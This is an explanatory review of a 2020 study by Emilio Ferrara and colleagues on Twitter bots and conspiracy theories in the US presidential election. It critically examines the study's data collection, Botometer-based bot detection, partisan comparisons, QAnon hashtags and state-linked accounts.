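# Emilio Ferrara on social media manipulation in the 2020 US presidential election

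## The 2020 study and the tweets behind it

*Characterizing social media manipulation in the 2020 U.S. presidential election* (2020), by Ferrara, Chang and colleagues, is a study of automated accounts and conspiracy theories on Twitter (now X) before the contest between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. It draws on more than 240 million tweets from the summer of 2020. The online journal *First Monday* published it on 28 October, six days before the vote.

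Emilio Ferrara, the lead author, is a professor of computer science and communication at the University of Southern California (USC). He also leads a research team at the USC Information Sciences Institute, according to the institute's page *Emilio Ferrara*. USC Annenberg, the university's communication school, reports that federal investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 election later cited his work on bots in that campaign.

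The 2020 study examined how much manipulation there was in the election discussion, and what kind, along two dimensions, automation and distortion. *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a book chapter by four of the study's five authors and one other researcher, defines both terms. Automation means the activity of social bots, which are social media accounts run wholly or partly by software, including those where a person writes some of the posts. Distortion covers false stories, rumours and conspiracy theories, whoever spreads them.

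Within distortion, Chang and colleagues separate misinformation, the organic spread of false or inaccurate information, from disinformation, its deliberate spread. Someone who sincerely believes that postal ballots lead to fraud and passes the claim on is spreading misinformation, while an operator who knows the claim is false and sets fifty accounts to repeat it is spreading disinformation. Because intent is rarely clear from a tweet, and because the researchers wanted to avoid ruling on the truth of millions of posts, they studied conspiracy theories as their example of distortion. Their measure is therefore much narrower than the term "distortion" suggests and would not count an ordinary false claim about a candidate's tax plan.

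Automation and distortion can occur separately, since a bot can post accurate campaign news and a person can invent a scandal without using one.

### The 2016 predecessor

Ferrara had co-written a similar study of the 2016 election. For *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016, using 23 hashtags and keywords about the candidates and the debates. They estimated that about 400,000 of the accounts, nearly 15%, were likely bots, and that these had posted about 3.8 million of the tweets, close to a fifth.

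Both numbers are projections. Bessi and Ferrara could score only the 50,000 most active accounts, using an early version of Botometer, a machine-learning tool that rates how much a Twitter account behaves like a bot. It flagged 7,183 of them, a little over 14%, and the researchers extrapolated from that sample to the remaining accounts. If bots are more common among the most active accounts, as one would expect because software can post around the clock, then 400,000 is too high. The estimate of the bots' share of tweets is more reliable, because those 50,000 accounts wrote about 60% of the tweets collected. The flagged accounts alone produced 2.3 million tweets, about 11% of the total.

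The 2016 work did not identify who was behind the bots. *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign*, Ferrara's article for a general audience, describes them as the creations of "unseen groups with unknown agendas".

### Collecting the tweets

The tweets for the 2020 study came from a much longer-running project, which Chen, Deb and Ferrara (2020) describe in *#Election2020*. From 20 May 2019, the team collected tweets through Twitter's streaming API, which delivered tweets in real time when they matched a list of chosen words or accounts. A match anywhere in a tweet's text or its accompanying data was enough, so the team did not need to list every variant of a word.

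The first list consisted mainly of the accounts of politicians then seeking either party's nomination, along with mentions of those accounts. The team also added general election keywords and hashtags that it had compiled by hand. When a candidate dropped out, the team usually stopped tracking the account, and sometimes resumed later. For instance, it removed Kamala Harris's account on 3 December 2019 and restored it on 20 June 2020, about seven weeks before Biden chose her as his running mate. The same day, it added other Democrats whom commentators were discussing for the job, such as Stacey Abrams, Tammy Duckworth and Gretchen Whitmer.

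20 June 2020 is also the first day of the study's window, and there is a practical reason to start there. In the 2021 journal version of *#Election2020*, Chen, Deb and Ferrara report that they upgraded their collection system on that date and that earlier data suffered more technical failures. On the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, echen102's *2020 US Presidential Election Tweet IDs* lists about fifty gaps between December 2019 and 19 June 2020, several of them a full day long. It lists none after that, though the summer sample may have other problems.

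The team published its first release on 1 October 2020, when it had collected more than 600 million tweets. The release contained 240,225,806 of them, from 20 June to 6 September. The *First Monday* study also reports 240 million tweets, but for a period three days longer, from 20 June to 9 September. At the first release's average of about three million tweets a day, the extra days would add roughly nine million, or less than 4%.

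The release contained only tweet IDs, the numbers that identify each tweet, because Twitter's rules did not let researchers share the tweets themselves. Anyone who wanted the text had to fetch it from Twitter again, a step known as hydration. Hydration cannot recover deleted tweets or tweets from accounts that Twitter has since suspended. This is a bigger problem for research on bots than for most research, because Twitter suspends bots when it catches them. Another team repeating the study from the IDs would therefore start with fewer of the accounts it was looking for.

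Version 1.12 of the collection, which Chen and colleagues analyse in the journal article, held 1,258,209,617 tweets and ran to 22 January 2021, two days after Biden's inauguration. The article gives the collection's start date as 1 December 2020, which must be a mistake for 2019. By version 1.33, the count on echen102's page had reached 1,603,585,911 tweets, 88% of them in English. The page listed 21 June 2021 as the end of regular updates.

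### What the sample can represent

The 240 million tweets are only part of what people said about the election on Twitter, because Twitter limited how much data it provided and searched only for tweets that matched the chosen terms.

The streaming API probably passed on every tweet that matched Chen and colleagues' list until the matches reached about 1% of all Twitter traffic, then held back the rest. Chen and colleagues describe it differently, as offering a 1% sample of Twitter from which it picked out the matching tweets, but the size of the dataset fits badly with that description. Three million matches a day from a 1% sample would imply around 300 million matching tweets a day across Twitter, when the usual estimate for all tweets, on all subjects and in every language, is about 500 million. The later releases also suggest a cap. Version 1.12 covers the debates, the vote and the Capitol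 riot and includes many added keywords, yet it still averages about three million tweets a day.

If this reading is right, the stream missed the most tweets when Twitter was busiest. Peaks around the party conventions would look flatter in the data than they were on Twitter, and the total of 240 million would depend more on the ceiling than on public interest in the election.

Chang and colleagues call their sample representative of each day's discussion, citing a 2013 comparison by Fred Morstatter and colleagues of the streaming API with Twitter's complete feed. That comparison is an awkward source for the claim. Bessi and Ferrara cited it in 2016 as a reason to avoid the streaming API, and used Twitter's search function instead to get every matching tweet. *Gender dynamics on Twitter during the 2020 U.S. Democratic presidential primary*, which used a separate collection of streamed election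 data, cites Morstatter and colleagues for the warning that such data are not necessarily representative of all Twitter activity on the subject. The cautious reading is better here because the 2020 team had no complete feed to check its own sample against.

The search terms are probably the bigger problem. Ferrara, writing for The Conversation in *On Twitter, bots spread conspiracy theories and QAnon talking points*, described the material as tweets "mentioning presidential candidates and election-related keywords". Most readers would take that to include any tweet with the word "Trump" in it. Yet in the sample of keywords that Chen and colleagues printed, the only terms active during the study's window are these:

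- "ballot"
- "mailin", "mail-in" and "mail in"

All four date from 20 June. After the study period ended, the team added "biden", "donald trump", "mike pence" and "kamala harris" on 12 September, and "trump", "MAGA" (Trump's slogan, Make America Great Again) and "trump2020" on 13 September.

The printed table is only an extract of the full list, which is in keywords.txt in the project's repository, so other general election words may have been in use over the summer. It would be odd, though, to add "trump" in September if the list already had an equivalent, since one match anywhere in a tweet was enough to collect it. The first release is also consistent with a list that lacked such general terms. Of its 40 or so most frequent two-word phrases, eleven contain an account name, ten of them @realDonaldTrump, and another six concern voting by post, such as "mail-in ballots" and "sorting machines".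 "MAGA" was among the top hashtags even though the team was not yet searching for it, presumably because those tweets also tagged a politician or mentioned a ballot.

So the study looked largely at tweets that were directed at politicians or passed on what politicians had written, along with some tweets about postal voting. The collection mostly missed people who wrote in July that Trump would win Ohio, unless they wrote it in a reply to @realDonaldTrump.

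A sample built on mentions may distort the count of bots, because tagging prominent people is a known bot tactic. The VentureBeat article *Study identifies thousands of Twitter bots amplifying conspiracy theories* cites Indiana University research which found that, over ten months in 2016 and 2017, bots aimed replies and mentions at influential users to push false stories before they went viral. If bots behaved that way in 2020, a sample built on mentions would contain a higher share of bots than a sample of all election talk. But many real people also tweet angrily at politicians, and the sample misses bots that push a hashtag without tagging anyone, both of which would lower the bot share. It's hard to say which effect is larger without a second sample selected on different terms.

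The account list could also skew the political balance of the data. Of the 54 accounts in the printed extract, only four belonged to Republicans (Trump and three challengers for the nomination). The imbalance reflects the crowded Democratic primary, and Trump's account probably attracted enough activity to make up for much of it. Still, the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning users in the data depend partly on whom the team chose to track.

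A sample of tweets also gives most weight to the people who tweet most, since each tweet is another chance to appear. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, which deals with the 2018 midterm elections, warns that sampling by tweet volume over-represents some accounts and so skews the picture of voters. Much of the volume is also repetition. *Analyzing voter behavior on social media during the 2020 US presidential election* reports that in the same collection for September and October 2020, mostly after the study's window, 69% of the tweets were retweets, 20% were replies and only 11% were original posts. The share of replies may well have been higher over the summer, when the list relied more on account names.

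Twitter's users also differed from the electorate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they were younger and more Democratic than the population. In the study's data, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont led the Democratic field in Twitter mentions for most of January and February 2020, but Biden won the nomination.

Comparisons within the sample are still useful. If accounts that look automated behave differently from accounts that look human, and both were collected the same way, the difference is worth explaining. Problems arise when someone treats a percentage of the sample as a percentage of Twitter, or compares it with the figures for 2016. Ferrara made the comparison with 2016 in The Conversation, writing that the situation "appears to be no better" than four years before. But the 2016 team searched for hashtags and keywords and tried to collect every match, while the 2020 team followed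 politicians' accounts through a capped stream. The share of bots could differ between two such samples even if the number of bots on Twitter stayed the same.

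## How the study identified bots and what they did

Chang and colleagues report that the study team ran Botometer on 32% of the users in the collection and dropped all tweets from the rest. The team labeled the tenth of scored users who looked most automated "bots" and the tenth who looked least automated "humans", and left out everyone in between. It then used hashtags from the two campaigns to label accounts as left-leaning (Biden) or right-leaning (Trump).

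*Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial for researchers by Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, explains that Botometer is trained on accounts already labeled as bots or humans. To score a new account, Botometer retrieves the account's 200 most recent tweets and any tweets that mention it. It converts these and the user's profile into more than 1,000 numerical features, such as the account's age, the timing of its posts and the number of verbs in them. Each of a large set of rules then classifies the account as more like the bots or the humans in the training data, and the combined results produce a score between 0 and 1. An account with a score of 0.7 is more bot-like than one with 0.3, but that does not mean it has a 70% chance of being a bot.

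The study used version 3 of the tool because version 4 did not come out until September 2020. Yang and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are usually not comparable, which is another reason not to compare the 2020 results with those from 2016.

Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2021), in *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies*, count 10,392,492 accounts in a dataset that is nearly the same but ends three days earlier. The 32% with bot scores would be about 3.3 million accounts, and each tenth of those about 333,000. According to Yang and colleagues, Twitter's limits let a researcher with one access key run the full version of Botometer on at most 43,200 accounts a day. At that rate, scoring 3.3 million accounts would take 77 days, which probably explains why two-thirds of all accounts in the data have no score.

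Chang and colleagues do not say how the team picked the accounts it scored. If the team started with the most active ones, as Bessi and Ferrara did in 2016, the scored group probably contained a higher share of bots than the full collection. Suspensions would have the opposite effect, because Botometer cannot score an account that Twitter has already removed.

### The 5% baseline

The top tenth is a fixed share of accounts, so its size doesn't measure how common bots are. If Twitter had removed every bot before the summer, the top tenth would have consisted entirely of human accounts and still numbered about 333,000.

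The team reported that about 5% of accounts were bots, but it described that figure in two ways. Ferrara wrote in The Conversation that bots made up about 5% of the accounts active in both left-wing and right-wing discussions, and he said much the same in Defense One's *Twitter Bots Promote Right-Wing Conspiracies, Paper Shows* (2020). Chang and colleagues give 5% as the share of bots among users who never shared a conspiracy theory, and 13% as the share among those who did.

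None of these sources gives the cut-off score behind the 5%, and counting the top tenth of scored accounts as bots does not fit the figures. Bots would then make up 10% of scored accounts. With bots at 13% of accounts that shared conspiracy theories and 5% of the rest, an overall share of 10% would require five in every eight accounts to be sharing them. Chang and colleagues put that proportion at only about a quarter, even among users who favoured right-leaning media. As a share of all 10.4 million accounts, the top tenth comes to 3.2%, which is lower than the figure for either group. So the 5% must come from a stricter threshold or a different set of accounts. Because the sources don't specify which, the 5% is weak evidence of how many bots there were.

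### Activity and retweets

The bots posted more than four million tweets and the humans more than one million. The two groups were the same size, so that is roughly 12 tweets per bot and three per human. Some of the gap results from the method, because the timing of an account's posts affects its bot score. The human group is also an odd benchmark because it consists of the accounts that least resemble bots, so it probably has fewer heavy users than the human population of political Twitter.

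Left-leaning bots were active in bursts around particular events, while right-leaning bots stayed highly active throughout. Chang and colleagues report that a few thousand bots could produce spikes around political events comparable to the volume from humans. Conservative humans also tweeted more regularly than liberal ones. Bots mostly retweeted humans on their own side, so right-leaning bots may have been steadier partly because the people they retweeted were.

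The researchers read a random sample of tweets from right-leaning bots and found similar combinations of hashtags, text that looked copied or templated, and many links to conspiracy websites. Tweets from left-leaning bots were less uniform and showed fewer signs of automation. Right-leaning bots also tended to have higher Botometer scores. Chang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence of heavier automation on the right, but it could also mean that the left-leaning "bots" included more humans misclassified by Botometer. In that case, the real imbalance between right-leaning and left-leaning bots was larger than the study's count suggests.

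More than 80% of retweets stayed within one political side. In a breakdown from the *First Monday* article quoted by Defense One, left-leaning humans retweeting each other made up 35% of retweets, and right-leaning humans retweeting each other made up 53%. If people had retweeted at random, with the two sides in about that proportion, around half of the retweets would have stayed within a side.

The labelling method may exaggerate the separation. A retweet carries the hashtags of the original, so the method could label a user "right-leaning" just for retweeting a post with a Trump campaign hashtag. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the team counted hashtags in retweets. However, they cite earlier research which found that the vast majority of people who post a campaign's hashtags support that campaign, so the division is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the method.

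The 35% and 53% also leave only 12% for retweets that crossed sides or involved a bot. That is hard to reconcile with a dataset in which bots posted about four in five tweets and retweeted heavily. The retweet analysis probably counted many more accounts as human than just the bottom tenth.

In USC's press release, *Election 2020 chatter on Twitter busy with bots and conspiracy theorists* (2020), Ferrara says the most important finding was that bots "exacerbate the consumption of content within the same political chamber". The retweet data support a weaker claim, that bots repeated partisan messages and some humans passed them on. Most of the traffic was humans retweeting their own side. To show that bots made the division worse, the team would have needed to estimate what people would have seen and shared without them.

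### Counting left and right

The published counts of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts do not agree:

| Source | Accounts counted | Right-leaning to left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| USC | Bots | 4 to 1 |
| USC | Humans | 2 to 1 |
| Defense One | Bots | About 2 to 1 |
| Chang and colleagues | Bots | Almost 85,000 to just over 18,000 (4.7 to 1) |
| Chang and colleagues | Humans | Over 8.5 million to over 2.5 million (3.4 to 1) |
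| Sharma and colleagues | Active accounts of both kinds | 500,804 to 610,430 (0.8 to 1) |

The human counts from Chang and colleagues, 8.5 million and 2.5 million, cannot be numbers of users. They add up to more than 11 million, but the whole collection had about 10.4 million accounts, and the bottom tenth should have had about 333,000. The counts may refer to tweets, but 11 million is also far more than the "more than one million" tweets that the chapter attributes to humans. This discrepancy remains unresolved. The bot counts, about 103,000 in all, do fit inside the top tenth.

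The press release's ratios seem to conflict with Ferrara's statement in The Conversation that bots made up about 5% of the accounts on both sides. In the release, right-leaning accounts outnumbered left-leaning ones by 4 to 1 among bots but only 2 to 1 among humans, which would mean bots were about twice as common on the right as on the left. Both statements could be true only if they describe different sets of accounts.

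Sharma and colleagues used a different method on the same collection and found more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. They started with 114,000 accounts that had each shared at least ten links from a list of news outlets with known political ratings. They grouped accounts into communities by who retweeted whom, and gave each community the average leaning of its members from the starting set. To keep the network manageable, they included only the 1.2 million accounts that appeared at least 20 times. They labeled 92% of these.

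A manual check of 224 accounts found an error rate of 4.46%. The left's lead would disappear if the method had mislabelled about 55,000 right-leaning accounts as left-leaning, or 4.9% of all labelled accounts. Errors at the measured rate would fall just short of that number, even if every error were of this kind.

The two methods capture different people. Sharma and colleagues would count someone who retweeted Biden supporters every day as left-leaning, even if that person never used a campaign hashtag. The hashtag count would leave that person out but include someone who used a Trump hashtag once all summer, whom the retweet method would miss. If Trump's supporters were keener on hashtags, the hashtag count would find a right-leaning majority even in an evenly divided population. The retweet method has a broader basis for its labels, but it covers only the most active 12% or so of accounts.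 Neither result is strong evidence of which side had more users on Twitter. The right's advantage among bots is better supported because the reports agree on its direction, but its size is uncertain.

### Can anyone detect bots reliably?

Twitter disputed this kind of research. In a blog post, Twitter (2020) defined a bot only as an automated account, and wrote that commercial services' findings about bots were rarely peer-reviewed and often did "not hold up to scrutiny". According to the Deccan Herald, a spokesman then objected to the USC study, telling reporters that research using only public data was "deeply flawed by design".

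Twitter had a point, since it could see account information that outsiders could not. But only Twitter could check the study against that information, and it had a commercial interest in low bot numbers. The Deccan Herald also reports that the study found about two-thirds of the bots spreading conspiracy theories were inactive by mid-September. If Twitter had suspended them, that would give the bot labels some independent support, though accounts also become inactive for other reasons.

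In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested the same version of Botometer that the USC team used. They collected scores every day for three months in 2019 for 4,134 accounts whose status they considered known, including American and German politicians, self-declared bots and accounts from Botometer's training data. Across all the accounts, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human about 85% of the time, compared with the 94% that Botometer's creators reported. Scores also changed over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one week and a human the next.

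The tool did better, at 93%, on American politicians and mostly English-language bots. That test is more relevant to a US election, but it was also easy, because a senator's official account and a self-declared bot are much simpler to tell apart than two anonymous accounts that constantly retweet Trump.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser were mainly concerned with how detectors perform when bots are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of accounts are bots and that a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of humans. Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag 160 of the 200 bots and 490 of the 9,800 humans. Only about a quarter of the 650 flagged accounts would be bots, and the apparent bot share would be 6.5%, more than three times the true share.

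Comparisons between groups can still be valid despite these errors, but only if the detector makes them at the same rate in each group. Suppose a second group also has 2% bots, but its humans are obsessive partisans, 12% of whom the detector wrongly flags. The apparent bot share there would be 13.4%, about double that of the first group, even though both groups have the same share of bots. This matters for the USC study because people who retweet constantly and use many hashtags look somewhat like bots.

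Yang and colleagues, including Ferrara, recommend that researchers compare whole distributions of scores where possible. If researchers need a cut-off, they should check it by labelling a batch of accounts from their own data by hand, or at least repeat the analysis at several cut-offs.

To demonstrate this, they collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies and Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, bots posted a larger proportion of the tweets about the cryptocurrencies than of those about Apple. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reversed the result, because the cryptocurrency discussions had many accounts with middling scores, while Apple's had more with very high scores.

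The 2020 study falls short of this guidance, at least as Chang and colleagues describe it. The accounts it classed as bots scored from 0.485 to 0.988, and the chapter suggests that some were partly automated. The researchers read sample tweets to see what the bots were posting, but the chapter gives no error rate from hand-labelled accounts and no results at a second cut-off. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one in ten accounts scoring above 0.96 is human. The proportion must be higher in a group that includes scores as low as 0.485.

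Some critics go further and reject the field. Cresci, Yang and colleagues respond to two such papers in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023, revised July 2025). Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil had called social bot research fundamentally flawed, partly because Botometer misjudged accounts they considered human. Cresci and colleagues answer that the pair tested one detector on a small set of public figures and counted automated headline-posting accounts as human. Chris Hays and others had shown that very simple rules could separate bots from humans in the standard test datasets, which suggested that detectors were learning quirks of the data. Cresci and colleagues reply that a rule fitted to one dataset will do well on it, which reveals little about general-purpose tools.

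Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, who co-wrote this defence, also wrote *Botometer 101*, so they were partly defending their own tool. Their points about definitions are still fair, because a test that counts partly automated accounts as human will record many "errors" in a detector designed to flag them. They also concede that bot detection is "nowhere near" solved, that no detector finds every type of bot, and that researchers disagree about whether bots do much to spread disinformation. They want researchers to validate a sample of labels by hand every time, even with an established tool, and to share the labels. The USC team's public release of tweet IDs included no such labels.

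The choice of detector and data can greatly change the share of users classified as bots. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) used the BotHunter tool on their own collection of tweets about the 2020 US election and classified 43% of users as bots, compared with the USC team's 5%. The two collections differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap of that size. It is safer to treat the "bots" in the USC results as accounts with bot-like behaviour, and to rely on the contrasts between left and right more than on any total.

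### Accounts that Twitter linked to foreign states

The team also studied accounts identified without Botometer. Twitter had banned these accounts for being part of state-backed operations and published data about them, and the researchers looked at which American users they reached. According to USC, operations in Ghana and Nigeria targeted left-leaning users over Black Lives Matter. Accounts tied to Saudi Arabia and Turkey had high engagement with right-leaning users, while Russian and Chinese accounts mostly targeted conservatives and left-leaning fringe groups.

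This evidence shows more reliably who ran the accounts, because Twitter could use private data. But it covers only the operations Twitter caught and chose to disclose. Engagement is also weak evidence of intent. A Saudi account that promotes its government may attract American conservatives even if its operators aren't trying to influence an American election.

The press release presents Ghana and Nigeria as new sources of interference alongside Russia, which is misleading because the people posting from West Africa were part of a Russian operation. In March, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) reported in *IRA in Ghana* that people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind much of the 2016 trolling, were using social media users in Ghana to target Black communities in the United States. A CNN investigation, republished by MyJoyOnline, found that Russia had outsourced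 the work to both countries.

By 2021 the authors were putting more emphasis on manipulation by Americans. Chang and colleagues describe the manipulation of 2020 as home-grown, in contrast to the foreign meddling of four years earlier. The contrast is plausible because much of the material came from American movements such as QAnon. But it is their interpretation and their data do not measure it, since Botometer cannot be used to find where an account's operator lives and they do not give separate counts of foreign and domestic accounts for either election.

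US intelligence agencies gave more weight to foreign governments in their assessment of foreign threats to the election, declassified in March 2021. They concluded that Vladimir Putin had authorised influence operations to damage Biden and support Trump, and that Iran had run a covert campaign against Trump. They judged that China had considered trying to change the outcome but had not gone ahead, although one senior intelligence officer partly dissented. The operations in USC's summary include Chinese accounts but none from Iran, so a list of banned accounts does not reliably show which governments were trying to sway the vote.

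The assessment also found that Russia had used intermediaries to pass claims about Biden to American media and to people close to Trump. When Americans then tweeted those claims, the tweets would have looked domestic to anyone working from Twitter data. When the study came out, Lindsay Gorman of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group that tracks foreign interference, told Defense One that it was becoming impossible to separate foreign operations from weaknesses in America's own information system.

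## QAnon, other conspiracy communities and the partisan divide

To measure distortion, the team tracked the hashtags of three families of conspiracy theories, which Chang and colleagues describe:

- QAnon is a far-right movement whose followers believed that Trump was fighting a secret ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers, and that an anonymous source called "Q" was leaking clues about it. Its hashtags included #qanon, #taketheoath and #wwg1wga ("where we go one, we go all").
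- The "-gate" theories are alleged scandals. Pizzagate accused senior Democrats of running a child sex ring through restaurants, and Obamagate accused the Obama administration of illegally spying on Trump's campaign.
- The COVID-19 theories concerned the origin, scale and treatment of the disease, under hashtags such as #plandemic and #fakevirus.

Ferrara wrote in The Conversation that accounts tweeting about one of the three families were likely to tweet about at least one other. This is partly because the stories overlap. Dilley, Welna and Foster (2021) explain in *QAnon Propaganda on Twitter as Information Warfare* that QAnon grew out of Pizzagate, and one of the #obamagate tweets that Chang and colleagues reproduce is about a "trafficking ring". Adding up the users of the three families would therefore count many people twice.

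QAnon users were the most active. Chang and colleagues found #wwg1wga in more than 600,000 tweets from 140,000 users, or about 4.3 tweets each, and #obamagate in 414,000 tweets from 125,000 users, or about 3.3 each. These totals seem to include retweets, which take little effort. Sharma and colleagues, who left retweets out, found "wwg1wga" 159,436 times and #obamagate 78,574 times in nearly the same data. If the two sets of counts cover the same accounts, that is about 1.1 written posts per #wwg1wga user and 0.6 per #obamagate user, a proportionally wider gap than in the totals. But believers can attach the motto #wwg1wga to a tweet on any subject, so its count may partly reflect how they signed their posts.

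### Bots in the conspiracy communities

Likely bots made up 13% of the accounts that shared conspiracy theories and 5% of the rest. This fits an earlier paper, *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies Are Populated by Twitter Bots?* (Ferrara, 2020), which found bots promoting political conspiracies among 43.3 million English tweets about the pandemic. The true difference could be smaller if Botometer misclassifies obsessive partisans as bots more often than other people. Chang and colleagues suggest that some bots promote whatever gets the most engagement, in which case their operators may not care about QAnon.

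Ferrara wrote in The Conversation that QAnon and similar theories "may not be quite as popular among real people" as media reports indicated, but that bots could spread them to users who would not otherwise have seen them. The *First Monday* article, in a passage quoted by Defense One, calls it "good news" that some of the popularity was not genuine.

This is only slightly good news, because removing the suspected bots would still leave 87% of the accounts sharing conspiracy theories. The claim about reach is plausible, but the published results describe who posted and retweeted, so they cannot show how many people saw or believed a bot's tweet.

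By 2021 the group was giving human users more of the blame. Chang and colleagues borrow the idea of a "new conspiracism" from the political theorists Nancy Rosenblum and Russell Muirhead, who argue that modern conspiracy claims often come without evidence and gain credibility because many people repeat them. Bots are well suited to such repetition, but Chang and colleagues also cite a study of Twitter from 2006 to 2017 by Soroush Vosoughi and others, which found that false stories spread further and faster than true ones even after the researchers removed bots from the analysis.

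Sharma and colleagues found the opposite in the election data, where tweets they classed as unreliable or conspiratorial took longer to reach people than reliable ones did. The two results are compatible because Vosoughi and colleagues compared true and false claims that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, while Sharma and colleagues included ordinary mainstream news, which starts with a large audience.

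Even when few accounts are bots, the others may be coordinated. Dilley and colleagues report evidence of large-scale coordination among accounts promoting QAnon between August 2020 and January 2021, with organised promoters posing as unconnected citizens, which people can do without automation. However, the researchers picked influencers and accounts already suspected of promoting QAnon, so their results provide little evidence about the movement's ordinary followers.

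Coverage of the study also included a figure of 20%, but sources differ on what it measures. According to both USC and Ferrara's article, about a fifth of the accounts sharing content from sites such as Breitbart and Infowars were likely bots. In Defense One, Ferrara says that bots associated with conspiracy groups accounted for up to 20% of the engagement with hyperpartisan news sites. The Deccan Herald reports that bots posted 20% of all tweets about the conspiracy theories.

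The version about accounts has the best support, because USC and Ferrara, the lead author, both put it in writing. The Deccan Herald's version could also be true. For 13% of accounts to post 20% of the tweets, the average bot would have to tweet about 1.7 times as much as the average other account, and the study found a much larger difference between its bots and humans. But neither USC nor Ferrara's article gives the figure in that form.

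### How large is the gap between right and left?

Chang and colleagues report that almost a quarter of users who mainly endorsed right-leaning media shared conspiracy theories, compared with about 2% of those who endorsed left-leaning media. USC describes the first group as "almost 12 times more likely" to do so. Defense One misreported the difference as "several orders of magnitude" (12 times is about one order of magnitude), and the Deccan Herald applied the ratio to bots instead of users.

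The two groups are not typical conservatives and liberals. USC's examples of right-leaning media are Breitbart, One America News Network and Infowars, which is well known for spreading conspiracy theories. Its examples of left-leaning and centrist outlets are mainstream newspapers and broadcasters such as *The New York Times* and the BBC. People who share Infowars links can be expected to share more conspiracy hashtags than people who share BBC links.

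The choice of theories is a bigger problem, because the counts miss left-wing users who spread other conspiracy theories. Trump is the hero of QAnon, while Pizzagate and Obamagate are accusations against Democrats. Of the two COVID-19 tweets that Chang and colleagues print, one calls the pandemic "a leftist design" and the other describes a plot to stop Trump's re-election. Someone on the left who invented a story about Trump's postmaster general burning ballots would have had no reason to use any of the hashtags. In a related study, Chang and colleagues did find some misinformation on the left, where users disputed the accurate claim that the Obama administration had not restocked N95 masks after the 2009 swine flu outbreak.

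Counting hashtags also mixes believers with critics, which probably makes the gap look too small. Sharma and colleagues checked 100 accounts they had labelled left-leaning that had used QAnon terms. Of these, 79 were opposing, ridiculing or just discussing the movement, and two were using a hashtag in an unrelated sense. The other 19 promoted QAnon, but the researchers concluded that these were mislabelled right-leaning accounts. If the same was true of the users behind the 2% figure, few of them were believers. The 12-to-1 ratio may well understate the divide over these theories, but it can't be used to compare how drawn the two sides are to conspiracy theories in general.

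Studies that identify misinformation by links to unreliable websites, instead of by chosen hashtags, also find more of it on the right, though the difference is usually smaller. In *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020) examined 15,056 Twitter accounts from June 2017, after removing likely bots. They scored each account's partisanship by the political leaning of the news sites it linked to, then measured the fraction of all its links that went to low-quality sites.

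More partisan users shared more low-quality links on both sides, but the relationship was about 50% steeper on the right, with a regression coefficient of 0.651 compared with 0.435 on the left. The method understates the difference because it included only accounts that had shared at least one low-quality link, which excluded 30% of active left-leaning users but only 5% of right-leaning ones.

The results of such studies depend on who decides which sites are unreliable. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* found that right-leaning accounts were more likely to share low-credibility links under every sampling method it compared, but it counted hyperpartisan sites as low-credibility, and Breitbart was by far the most common. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2020) avoided that problem by not counting links to Breitbart. Its researchers ran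 groups of automated accounts with no political preferences and gave each group a different news source to follow first. In the feeds of the accounts that started with Breitbart, almost 15% of links came from low-credibility sites, more than in any other group.

Conservatives may share more misinformation partly because they see more of it. Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, found that conservatives were more likely both to see and to share it in Twitter discussions of COVID-19. Some of it may come from politicians. *Social media sharing by political elites* (2022) reports that Republican members of Congress became increasingly likely to link to untrustworthy sites, which could supply their supporters with false claims and make sharing them seem more acceptable.

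In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) address the charge that academics and fact-checkers are biased against conservatives. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, Twitter suspended the pro-Trump users at 4.4 times the rate of the pro-Biden users. The pro-Trump users also shared significantly more links to untrustworthy sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites.

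Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes, a system on X in which users attach corrections to posts. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it that way. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 13,658 posts by Republicans and 5,911 posts by Democrats received notes rated helpful, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. A separate sample suggested that Democrats still wrote more of the posts on X, so posting volume would not explain the difference. The result is strong evidence that biased raters did not create the asymmetry, although it covers a different period and a much-changed platform, and users may be quicker to write notes on posts that attract a lot of attention.

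These ratios measure somewhat different things, but together they make it very likely that the right shared more misinformation than the left in this period. They also suggest that 12 to 1 is too high for misinformation as a whole.

### Finding the QAnon accounts

Sharma and colleagues followed up by examining QAnon more closely. They began with 92,065 accounts that had used at least one of 30 terms in an original tweet, reply or quote tweet. They dropped the 7,661 accounts labelled left-leaning and the 10,085 whose leaning they couldn't determine, which left about 74,300 "QAnon accounts".

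The researchers checked 100 of the remaining accounts and judged all of them to be QAnon promoters. They also judged 89 of 100 accounts with undetermined leaning to be promoters, so dropping that group probably excluded around 9,000 real promoters.

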